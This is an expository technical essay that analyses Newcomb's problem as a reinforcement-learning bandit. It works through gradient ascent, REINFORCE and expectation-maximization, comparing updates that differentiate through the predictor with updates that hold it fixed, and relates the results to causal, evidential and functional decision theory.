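# Newcomb's problem and transparent Newcomb under policy search that differentiates through the predictor

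## Newcomb's problem as a search over policy parameters

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory about a choice that someone else has predicted. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record examines the agent and puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing, or leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not what the predictor expected.

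Philosophers mostly ask what the agent should do once it stands in front of the boxes. The problem changes when the agent is a program with adjustable parameters and a search procedure looks for the values that earn the most. The prediction then depends on those values, and the search may or may not take that dependence into account.

### The two classic arguments

The argument for one-boxing treats the choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the average payoffs when the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing pays R × 1,000,000 dollars and two-boxing pays 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. At R = 0.9 that is $900,000 against $101,000, and one-boxing pays more for every R above 0.5005. This comparison follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with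 the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) write the agent's belief about the hidden state s (here, the content of the opaque box) as P(s | a), so the belief varies with the action a being considered.

The argument for two-boxing is that the predictor has already acted, so the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case. Causal decision theory generalizes this reasoning: the agent assigns a state s the same probability P(s) under every action, because no action causes s. Two-boxers usually leave with less money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*,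 causal decision theorists reply that this is an unusual problem that rewards irrationality. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, also defend two-boxing, but they reject the causal dominance principle as false and argue on other grounds.

Neal writes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) attributes the disagreement partly to authors often claiming that one theory outperforms another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

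The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two sides, on which a rational person who has the chance to prepare should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition prompts the favorable prediction. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational once the boxes are in place. A search over policies selects something much like a disposition before the predictor makes its prediction.

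### A predictor that reads probabilities

Agents who toss coins complicate the story. Nozick excluded them by stipulation: a predictor who foresees that the agent will randomize leaves the opaque box empty. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, and Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, uses a gentler rule. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor puts the million in the box with the same probability p. Weighting the payoff of each combination of prediction and action by its probability gives, in dollars,

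1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)² = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

One-boxing when the box is empty pays nothing, so it adds nothing to the sum. The sum is largest at p = 1, and Aaronson concludes that randomness leaves the paradox essentially unchanged.

When participants randomize, the evidence about the opaque box comes from their probability p of one-boxing rather than from the action they end up taking. Neal imagines that half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It predicts each person's likelier action and is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full, and the coin toss that then decides the action gives no further evidence about the box, because p is a common cause of the prediction and the action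 and is already known. An evidential reasoner who takes p as given therefore has no reason left to one-box, but one who is deciding what p should be has as much reason as before. When p is the thing being decided, as Neal observes, evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 under Aaronson's rule and causal decision theory recommends p = 0.

Everitt and colleagues draw a related distinction between conditioning on the next action and conditioning on the whole future policy. Their two versions of evidential decision theory agree on one-step decisions because the paper considers only deterministic policies, and a deterministic policy for a single step is just an action. If policies can randomize, a single-step policy is no longer the same thing as an action.

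With human participants, a predictor who knows p exactly is a rather artificial figure. With software it is much less so. Everitt and colleagues remark that a predictor may have access to an AI's source code. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, add that AI systems can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone who knows the code can predict the distribution from which they draw. It may not be feasible to extract exact probabilities from the code, but one can always estimate them by running the program repeatedly. The simplest predictor of this kind runs one copy of the program once, with fresh random numbers, and fills the box if the copy one-boxes. It fills the box with probability exactly p, and its draw is independent of the one the agent makes later. (A predictor that also had the agent's random seed could foresee the action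 itself, which restores the classic problem.)

Milder cases don't require access to code. Bell and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars. If other drivers have learned that a certain make of car rarely takes risks, they may cut it off more often. They are responding to the car's general policy, regardless of what it does that day.

### The payoffs and the objective J(p)

Bell and colleagues build their version on the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In their generalization, the Newcomblike decision process, both may also depend directly on the policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Their version of Newcomb's problem is a bandit, a process with only one state, and reduces the amounts to 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent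 one. The predictor draws its prediction from the agent's action probabilities, independently of the action the agent later draws.

| | One-boxing predicted (probability p) | Two-boxing predicted (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes (probability p) | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes (probability 1 − p) | 15 | 5 |

The payoff is 10 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, plus 5 if the agent takes both boxes. Two-boxing is therefore worth 5 more whatever the prediction.

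With one state and two actions, a single number p fixes the whole policy. This is the policy parameter. In a neural network there would be a great many parameters and p would be a function of them, but the logic would be the same. Let J(p) stand for the expected reward of policy p when the predictor responds to that same p. Each cell of the table occurs with the product of its row and column probabilities, so

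J(p) = 10p² + 0 · p(1 − p) + 15(1 − p)p + 5(1 − p)².

This expands to 10p² + 15p − 15p² + 5 − 10p + 5p², which simplifies to J(p) = 5 + 5p. An agent that always two-boxes averages 5, one that tosses a fair coin averages 7.5, and one that always one-boxes averages 10. Bell and colleagues consider it the key feature of the problem that two-boxing yields the higher reward for any fixed policy, yet a policy's expected reward rises with its probability of one-boxing. For anyone who agrees that policies are what should be judged, J(p) also provides the explicit standard of performance that Sjölander finds missing from much of the debate.

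This tension would not arise if the predictor foresaw the action itself with fixed accuracy. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing would average 0.9 × 10 = 9 and two-boxing 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, whatever the policy. Bell and colleagues note that one can model this version as a regular Markov decision process. A learner that tracked the average reward of each action would come to prefer one-boxing.

### Optimizing a policy and inferring an action

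Finding the best p is an optimization problem. A substantial literature recasts such problems as inference, and in Newcomb's problem it matters a good deal what one infers. Levine (2018) describes both approaches in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. In policy search, one looks for the parameters that maximize expected total reward, and the actions are random events that the policy generates. In control as inference, one adds a yes-or-no variable for success, whose probability grows exponentially with the reward. One then assumes that success occurred and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions probably led to it, so the action becomes a latent (unobserved) variable. Levine points out that the resulting distribution over actions does not depend on how the policy is parameterized, and that it optimizes a slightly different objective from expected reward.

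With the payoffs in the table, the two approaches can end up on opposite sides. Begin with the action as the unknown. Give both actions equal prior probability, as Levine does, and let the predictor have predicted one-boxing with some fixed probability, independently of the action. Two-boxing pays 5 more under either prediction, so success is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under two-boxing as under one-boxing. Given success, the agent two-boxed with probability 148/149, or about 0.993. The predictor's own probability has canceled out. (Strictly, one should first subtract 15 from every payoff so that no exponential exceeds 1, but this leaves the ratios alone.)

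*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) treats the policy as the unknown. It gives each policy a weight equal to the exponential of its expected return, and treats actions and states as outcomes of running the policy. The two deterministic policies, always one-boxing and always two-boxing, have expected returns J(1) = 10 and J(0) = 5. Their weights are therefore in the ratio e⁵ to 1, and this time one-boxing receives probability 0.993. The result changes because the first calculation treated the prediction as independent of the action, while the second makes it depend on the policy. Levine and Tolpin both define their models for environments that respond only to states and actions, so applying them to a predictor goes beyond what either proposes. Still, the application shows that the instruction "assume success and infer what to do" is not yet well defined when something in the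 environment reads the policy.

Inferring actions by assuming success also changes the probabilities of chance events. It multiplies the odds that the opaque box was full by e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, as though the agent could count on a lucky draw by the predictor. Levine explains that one possible outcome with a very high value can dominate the calculation even when other outcomes are likely and very bad, which makes the resulting policy risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this optimism as an artifact of exact inference in the model. Tolpin avoids it by averaging the rewards before taking the exponential, whereas control as inference takes the exponentials first. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) argues that planning when outcomes depend on chance is a distinct type of inference, which none of the usual types matches exactly.

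Some planning algorithms optimize policy parameters and then choose actions, while others optimize the action sequence directly, as *Approximate Inference for Stochastic Planning in Factored Spaces* (2022) notes. Expectation-maximization, which Toussaint and Storkey used to compute optimal policies in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006), combines the two approaches. It alternates between inferring hidden histories and refitting the policy parameters. The refitting matters because, according to *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), methods that keep the prior policy fixed converge, in the exact case, to a regularized optimum, which trades off reward against closeness to the prior, while methods that keep updating the prior converge to the standard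 optimum. When the environment contains a predictor, one must also decide how the refitting step treats it.

### Including the predictor's response or holding it fixed

In J(p), p is both the probability that the agent one-boxes and the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. Suppose the current policy has p = 0.5 and the search is considering p = 0.6. The search then evaluates an agent that one-boxes 60% of the time. The box is full 60% of the time if the objective includes the predictor's response, but only 50% of the time, as under the current policy, if the search holds the predictor fixed.

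When the search holds the predictor fixed, the predictor still adapts between updates. After the update, it reads the new policy and fills the box with probability 0.6, which the search then treats as constant. Each update uses the predictor's current response but ignores how changing p will change that response. Gradient ascent, which moves a parameter in the direction that raises the objective, and expectation-maximization can each either hold the predictor fixed or account for how its response depends on p.

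The choice only partly resembles the old dispute between P(s | a) and P(s). The search sets p before the predictor reads it, so p has a causal effect on the contents of the box, and a causal decision theorist choosing p at that point would have good reason to include that effect. A programmer may leave the effect out without any philosophical commitment, either because they have no model of the predictor to differentiate through or because their learning method assigns values to actions and not to policies.

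## The standard Newcomb problem solved by gradient ascent

At each step of gradient ascent, the program calculates the slope of the objective at the current parameter value and moves the parameter a short distance uphill. Baxter and Bartlett (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, apply the method directly to a policy's average reward, because a learner can estimate the values of states quite accurately and still derive a bad policy from the estimates. In Newcomb's problem, J(p) rises all the way to p = 1, but whether gradient ascent on the policy finds one-boxing depends on which slope the program uses.

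### The two slopes

It helps to keep the agent and the predictor apart for a moment. Let q be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The agent collects the 10 with probability q, whichever action it takes, and collects the extra 5 with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is

V(p, q) = 10q + 5(1 − p).

Setting q = p recovers the objective:

J(p) = V(p, p) = 10p + 5 − 5p = 5 + 5p.

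By the chain rule, the slope of J has two parts:

dJ/dp = ∂V/∂p + (∂V/∂q)(dq/dp) = −5 + 10 × 1 = +5.

When p rises by 0.01, the agent forgoes the transparent box in one more round out of a hundred, which loses 0.05 per round on average. The predictor also fills the opaque box in one more round out of a hundred, which gains 0.10 per round on average. The full gradient includes both effects, but the frozen-predictor gradient treats q as a constant, so it includes only the loss, ∂V/∂p = −5.

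Neither slope depends on p, so neither search stops partway. Ascent on the full gradient ends at p = 1 with a reward of 10, while ascent on the frozen-predictor gradient ends at p = 0 with a reward of 5. The table shows both searches from p = 0.5 with a step size of 0.02, which moves p by 0.1 per update.

| Update | Full gradient: p | Reward | Frozen predictor: p | Reward if the predictor stayed put | Reward once it responds |
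|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | – | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

In the frozen-predictor run, each update follows the computed gradient and should raise the reward by 0.5, but it lowers the reward by 0.5 instead. The first update moves p from 0.5 to 0.4. If the predictor kept filling the box half the time, this would raise the reward from 7.5 to V(0.4, 0.5) = 8. But the predictor responds to the new policy by filling the box 40% of the time, so the reward falls to 7.

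The same algebra applies to any prize M in the opaque box and any guaranteed sum K in the transparent one, with V(p, q) = Mq + K(1 − p) and J(p) = K + (M − K)p. The full gradient is M − K and the frozen-predictor gradient is −K. With the traditional amounts, these are +999,000 and −1,000 dollars. Because the frozen-predictor gradient does not depend on M, a larger prize would not change the direction of that search. If M were smaller than K, both gradients would be negative and lead to two-boxing, so there would be no puzzle. A less accurate predictor responds more weakly to p, which shrinks the positive term. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses different payoffs, under which one-boxing is the best policy only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55.

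### A logistic parameter

Programs seldom store a probability directly, because an update could push it below 0 or above 1. Instead, they often store an unrestricted number θ and convert it with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The chain rule then multiplies both gradients by the slope of this function, dp/dθ = p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so the full gradient becomes +1.25 and the frozen-predictor gradient becomes −1.25.

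Start at θ = 0, which corresponds to p = 0.5, and use a step size of 1. The first full-gradient step moves θ to 1.25 and p to 0.777. There the factor p(1 − p) is 0.173, the gradient is 0.866, and the second step moves θ to 2.12 and p to 0.892. Two more steps bring p to 0.931 and 0.949, with a reward of 9.74. The frozen-predictor run is the mirror image: p falls to 0.223, 0.108, 0.069 and 0.051, and the reward after four steps is 5.26. (The symmetry is an accident of the payoffs. It holds because 10 is exactly twice 5.)

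With this parameter, p never quite reaches 0 or 1, and progress slows near both ends. After a hundred full-gradient steps, the agent still two-boxes about 0.2% of the time. An agent that starts at p = 0.999 and follows the frozen-predictor gradient still one-boxes about 99.8% of the time after a hundred steps, and takes roughly 200 to fall to p = 0.5. For much of that time, its behavior would be hard to tell from that of an agent that had settled on one-boxing.

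### What REINFORCE estimates

So far the programmer has been able to write down V(p, q). Usually nobody can, and the learner has only the rewards it receives. REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, estimates the slope from those rewards. According to Baxter and Bartlett, it pioneered the gradient approach to reinforcement learning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind this estimate step by step.

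Expected reward is the sum of P(h)R(h) over possible histories h, where P(h) is the probability of a history and R(h) is its reward. Differentiating this sum replaces each P(h) with its derivative, and we can't sample histories from derivatives because they aren't probabilities. But the derivative of P(h) equals P(h) times the derivative of log P(h), and statisticians call this second factor the score. The gradient is therefore the average of reward times score over histories generated by the current policy, so we can estimate it just by running the policy.

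A history in the Newcomb bandit consists of a prediction and an action. The two are drawn independently, so P(h) is a product, log P(h) is a sum, and the total score is the prediction's score plus the action's. In the general case, Shen and colleagues split log P(h) into terms for the initial state, the agent's actions and the environment's transitions. They set the derivatives of the initial-state and transition terms to zero, reasoning that neither term depends on the policy's parameters. This is true of any ordinary Markov decision process. In the Newcomb bandit, the prediction serves as the initial state, hidden from the agent, and its probability is p.

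When p is the parameter, the score of an action is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. The predictor's draw has the same probabilities, so it has the same scores. At p = 0.5 the scores are +2 and −2, and the four histories are equally likely.

| Prediction | Action | Reward | Reward × score of action | Reward × score of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | 10 | +20 | +20 |
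| One-boxing | Two-boxing | 15 | −30 | +30 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| **Average** | | **7.5** | **−5** | **+10** |

The action's score alone gives the frozen-predictor gradient of −5. The score of the predictor's draw adds 10, for a full gradient of +5. These values are the same for any p strictly between 0 and 1, not only p = 0.5. The action's score gives the average reward of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing, 10p − (10p + 5) = −5. The score of the predictor's draw gives the average reward when the box is full minus the average when it is empty, [10 + 5(1 − p)] − 5(1 − p) = 10.

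Standard REINFORCE uses only the action's score, so it follows the frozen-predictor gradient even though the predictor responds to each new policy. The agent receives the resulting rewards, but the formula that converts them into a gradient estimate omits the policy's effect on the prediction. More data makes the estimate of −5 more precise without bringing it closer to +5.

Basic REINFORCE credits each action with the reward of the whole history, including rewards the agent obtained earlier. A standard refinement drops those earlier rewards, and Shen and colleagues show that this does not change the expected gradient. Given what happened before the action, the earlier rewards are constant and the action's score averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. In the Newcomb bandit, the predictor acts first and determines whether the agent gets the 10, which the agent then collects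 under either action. The 10 therefore cancels out of the action's part of the gradient, leaving only the 5 for the transparent box. This argument closely resembles the two-boxer's reasoning that the contents of the box are already fixed. The argument is valid for the action's score, but it does not apply to the prediction's score, where the prize accounts for the entire +10.

Other common variants don't restore the missing term. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces noise but doesn't change the expected gradient. Shen and colleagues also trace PPO and GRPO, two methods for training language models, back to the formula that omits the environment's score. Adjusting a policy is therefore not enough to make an ordinary policy-gradient method learn to one-box. However, if the predictor sees the sampled action before it fills the box, the prize depends on the action, and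 the action's score alone gives +5.

### Supplying the missing term

When the predictor runs one copy of the agent's program, the copy's action is a draw from the policy that the search is adjusting. The programmer can add the scores of the copy's action and the agent's own action, then multiply the sum by the reward. This requires no special access to the predictor, because the reward is 10 or 15 if the copy one-boxed and 0 or 5 if it two-boxed. The programmer must know, however, that the predictor's draw comes from the policy. For environments that respond to the policy in more complicated ways, *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that adds two terms to the classical gradient, one for shifts in the rewards and one for shifts in the transitions.

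Policy search can also estimate the slope without a model of the predictor, by comparing whole policies. If the predictor reads p = 0.45 in one set of rounds and p = 0.55 in another, the expected average rewards are 7.25 and 7.75, and dividing the difference by 0.1 gives a slope of 5. This estimate is noisy because single rewards range from 0 to 15. Even with 2,000 rounds at each setting, the difference of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.18. With many parameters, testing each one separately would also take a great many trials. The predictor must also read each new policy before responding to it. If it keeps responding to p = 0.5, the expected averages are 7.75 and 7.25, and the estimated slope is −5.

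Adding the copy's score closely resembles an idea in decision theory. Several philosophers and computer scientists have suggested that an agent facing the boxes should consider whether it is real or a simulation the predictor is running. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the case in which the agent assigns each possibility a probability of one half. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box and is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The average advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500, so even causal decision theory recommends it. Neal, who defends two-boxing against predictors that rely on statistics about groups of people, agrees that one-boxing is right when the predictor simulates the participant's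 thoughts.

The agent might be in either of two places, so doubling the $499,500 gives the combined effect on both, $999,000, which is the full gradient, M − K. With the smaller payoffs, the causal effects are +10 in the simulation and −5 in reality, the same as the two numbers obtained from the scores. Cooper and colleagues show that, under suitable beliefs about where the agent might be, causal decision theory permits the best policy in a much wider class of problems, if the environment's response is a differentiable function of the agent's policy. The gradient calculation also requires this differentiability, but it doesn't require those beliefs. It gives +5 even if the agent is certain that it is not a simulation, or has no beliefs at all.

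### Does the result favor one-boxing?

The search that differentiates through the predictor ends at p = 1 and earns twice as much, but this doesn't vindicate one-boxing. A causal decision theorist who sets p before the predictor reads it would also count the predictor's response, and so can endorse that search without giving up two-boxing.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the same observation about human choices, although they reject causal decision theory. They compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking is harmless. Suppose someone offers a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. The first is to one-box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The second is to refrain from smoking, and it takes effect before the cancer spreads. The causal decision theorist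 would "leap at the first opportunity, and scorn the second", because only the commitment to one-box improves the odds of the large payoff.

The full gradient makes the same distinction. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. If s is the probability of smoking and c the probability of survival, the expected payoff is 1,000,000c + 1,000s. Changing s does not affect the lesion, so c stays constant, and the full and frozen-predictor gradients are both +1,000. A search on the full gradient ends with an agent that one-boxes and smokes. The search counts a dependence only if changing the parameter changes the environment, which is a causal criterion. A naive evidential reasoner, who goes by correlations alone, would one-box but not smoke.

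The calculation therefore shows that one-boxing is the best policy to install before the predictor reads it. The philosophical dispute is about what to choose later. Neal considers it crucial that participants have ample time to think after the predictor has irrevocably set up the boxes, because any earlier deliberation might influence the prediction. By then p has no causal effect on q, so the frozen-predictor gradient, which sets dq/dp to zero, gives the causal decision theorist's answer, p = 0.

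The agreement about policies also depends on when the predictor gets its information. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who chooses a policy at any time after that will still choose two-boxing. A comment on the LessWrong essay *can you control the past* makes a similar point about agents that use causal reasoning to design their own replacement for causal decision theory. The replacement will one-box if the predictor examines the agents after they have adopted it, but will two-box if the examination came earlier, even if the predictor could foresee the outcome of the redesign.

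A predictor could also inspect a programmer and a computer before a training run, correctly work out which p the run will end at, and fill the box with that probability. Causal decision theory then gives the programmer no reason to include the +10 term in the update rule, since no update can change what is in the box. Without that term, the run ends at two-boxing with a reward of 5, whereas a programmer who included it would get 10. The two theories now disagree about the search itself, so it no longer helps to reply that causal decision theory also favors the one-boxing policy.

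Yudkowsky and Soares deny that one-boxing requires a commitment. An agent can take one box when the time comes, and if it does so predictably, the box will be full. Their functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the agent and an accurate predictor both evaluate, and selects the output that would have the best results. In the notation used here, this means comparing values of V(p, p) even after the prediction has been made. The two-boxer compares values of V(p, q) with q fixed, and so relies on combinations such as V(0.4, 0.5) = 8 that no agent earns on average from a predictor that reads p correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as the central flaw in causal decision theory, because the agent has to evaluate a different choice by imagining that a reliable predictor would have gotten that choice wrong.

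Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the defense that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrationality. One can always construct a problem that rewards a silly rule, such as choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet, but Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how it decides. They call a problem fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in it. The Newcomb bandit is fair in this sense, since its payoffs depend on p and not on the method that produced p. They concede that fairness still lacks a precise definition. If someone punishes everybody who acts like a copy of one particular agent, that agent always loses, although the outcome depends only on behavior.

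A two-boxer can answer that every one-boxer could have done better. Neal recounts the old example of a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whatever the opaque box held, and an agent at p = 1 would get 15 by following that advice once. The one-boxer replies that an agent disposed to follow the advice would have had a lower p, which the predictor would have read.

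How convincing this reply is depends on whether the predictor responds to the individual policy. In the scenarios where Neal recommends two-boxing, the predictor instead sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and relies on how often members of each category have one-boxed in the past. If one student raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 after the examination, the category and its record stay the same, so dq/dp is zero and the full gradient for that student is −K. The positive term returns if all members of the category are copies of one program that a single search adjusts, and the predictor collects its statistics after the adjustment.

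## The standard Newcomb problem solved by expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization (EM) fits a model to partly observed data by alternating between inferring the hidden part and refitting the model. A planner can use it by treating everything that happens in a round as hidden and assuming only that the round went well. Unlike gradient ascent, EM needs no step size, and in an ordinary environment none of its updates can lower the expected reward. In Newcomb's problem, this guarantee depends on whether the refitting step includes the predictor.

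### Reward as the probability of success

Dividing each payoff in the Newcomb bandit by 15, the largest payoff, gives a number between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the probability that a round counts as a success. This probability is 1 if the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is full, and 0 if it takes only the opaque box and it is empty. A policy's overall chance of success is then J(p)/15, so the policy most likely to succeed also has the highest expected reward.

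Problems with many steps take more work because rewards add up over time while probabilities multiply. Toussaint and Storkey solved this by assuming that the process stops at a random time T with probability γ^T(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that sets how quickly later rewards lose value, and that only the reward at that last step determines success. The probability of success is then proportional to the expected discounted return. A Newcomb round has a single step, so the simple version is enough.

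The E-step calculates the probability of each history given that the round succeeded. By Bayes' rule, a history h has weight w(h) = P(h)R(h)/J(p), which is its probability times its reward, divided by the expected reward. The calculation at p = 0.5 is as follows.

| Prediction | Action | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One-boxing | 0.25 | 10 | 2.50 | 1/3 |
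| One-boxing | Two-boxing | 0.25 | 15 | 3.75 | 1/2 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 1/6 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **7.50** | **1** |

The M-step keeps the weights fixed and finds the parameter that maximizes the weighted average of log P(h), where P(h) is the probability of history h under that parameter.

To see why this can't lower J, let p′ be any new policy. Its expected reward, J(p′), equals J(p) times the weighted average of P′(h)/P(h), the ratio of each history's new probability to its old one. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

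log J(p′) − log J(p) ≥ the weighted average of log [P′(h)/P(h)].

The right-hand side is zero if the policy stays the same. The M-step picks the p′ that maximizes it, so its value is at least zero, and J(p′) is at least J(p). *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Xu, 2025) points out that the guarantee still holds if the M-step increases the right-hand side without maximizing it.

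*Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs* (Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey, 2006) applies expectation-maximization to an agent in an ordinary environment, a 15 × 20 maze whose walls are traps. A random walk reached the goal with probability 0.000015. The probability rose to 0.17 after one update, 0.44 after two, 0.48 after three and 0.61 after four.

### The term that the M-step leaves out

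Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea of using EM for reinforcement learning in a 1997 paper. Toussaint and Storkey made it a planning method for problems of unlimited length. By 2012, when Furmston and Barber published *Efficient Inference in Markov Control Problems*, researchers had applied it to optimal control and robotics. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) combined it with neural networks in an algorithm called MPO, which learned to control simulated walkers and humanoids. Xu uses EM to train language models to reason, with each history consisting of a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The method scored higher than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on mathematics tests, although GRPO failed to learn at all in one of them.

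All these methods simplify the M-step by dropping terms that do not depend on the new policy. The probability of a history is a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's, so its logarithm is a sum. Toussaint and colleagues drop the terms for the initial state and the transitions, which leaves only the logarithms of the action probabilities. Furmston and Barber's M-step has the same form, and so does the M-step in Furmston and Lever (2015), *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*. Abdolmaleki and colleagues drop the terms that are independent of the policy parameters. Xu drops the probability of the question, because the source of questions does not depend on the model being trained.

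The simplification is correct for the problems these papers consider, because the omitted term is a constant and doesn't affect where the objective reaches its maximum. In the Newcomb bandit, the prediction contributes log p or log(1 − p) to the sum, so leaving it out moves the maximum.

EM makes the same omission as REINFORCE, for the same reason. Furmston and Barber show that the two methods are closely related. A policy gradient averages the scores under the reward-weighted distribution of histories for the current policy, while EM computes that distribution for the old policy and holds it fixed until the M-step is complete.

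### Two ways to refit the policy

Suppose an agent with p = 0.5 plays 400 rounds against a predictor that runs one copy of the agent's program, and each combination of prediction and action comes up 100 times. The agent earns 1,000 from the rounds where both it and the copy one-box, 1,500 from those where only the copy does, nothing from those where only the agent does, and 500 from those where neither does. Its total is 3,000.

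Frozen-predictor EM refits p to the agent's own actions. Rounds in which the agent one-boxed produced 1,000 of the 3,000, so the new p is 1/3. Full EM refits p to both the agent's and the copy's actions, since both are drawn from the same policy. Rounds in which the copy one-boxed produced 2,500 of the 3,000, or 5/6. The new p is the average of 1/3 and 5/6, or 7/12 (about 0.583).

The general formulas follow in the same way. The weights in the table have the denominator J(p) = 5(1 + p). Given success, the agent one-boxed with probability

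10p² / 5(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p),

and the predictor predicted one-boxing with probability

[10p² + 15p(1 − p)] / 5(1 + p) = p(3 − p)/(1 + p).

The frozen-predictor update sets p to the first expression. The full update sets p to the average of the two, which simplifies to p(p + 3)/(2(1 + p)).

| Update | Full EM: p | J(p) | Frozen-predictor EM: p | J(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 0.500 | 7.50 |
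| 1 | 0.583 | 7.92 | 0.333 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 0.660 | 8.30 | 0.167 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 8.64 | 0.048 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 0.785 | 8.93 | 0.004 | 5.02 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 9.16 | 0.000 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 9.78 | 0.000 | 5.00 |

Both versions use the same E-step with the same old parameters. In each, the weights describe a predictor that has read the current policy but not the next one. The E-step in full EM therefore doesn't need to model the predictor's response to the next policy. Full EM reaches one-boxing because its M-step treats the prediction as something that p controls.

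The E-step conditions on success, which makes favorable chance events more probable. At p = 0.5 the opaque box is full half the time, but given success it was full with probability 5/6. In an ordinary environment this would be luck that a planner should not count on repeating, and the standard M-step is right to discard it. In Newcomb's problem the agent can make a full box more likely by raising p, and full EM uses the higher probability of a full box given success as evidence for raising p.

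### How the guarantee fails

The inequality above shows where the frozen-predictor version goes wrong. Consider its first update, from p = 0.5 to p = 1/3. The agent's actions contribute

(1/3) log(0.667) + (2/3) log(1.333) = +0.057

to the right-hand side. If that were the whole sum, the new expected reward would be at least 7.5 × e^0.057, or 7.94. Against a predictor that kept filling the box half the time, this would be true: the reward would rise to V(1/3, 0.5) = 8.33. But the prediction contributes

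(5/6) log(0.667) + (1/6) log(1.333) = −0.290,

which the frozen-predictor M-step leaves out. The complete sum is −0.233, so the inequality guarantees only 5.94. The actual reward is 6.67, down from 7.5.

Full EM maximizes the complete sum. Its first update makes the sum +0.028, which guarantees a reward of at least 7.71, and the actual reward is 7.92. The proof of steady improvement therefore holds unchanged in Newcomb's problem, provided that P(h) is the probability of the whole history. Frozen-predictor EM guarantees only that each update improves the reward against the predictor's last response. The proof allows J to fall at every update, as it does here.

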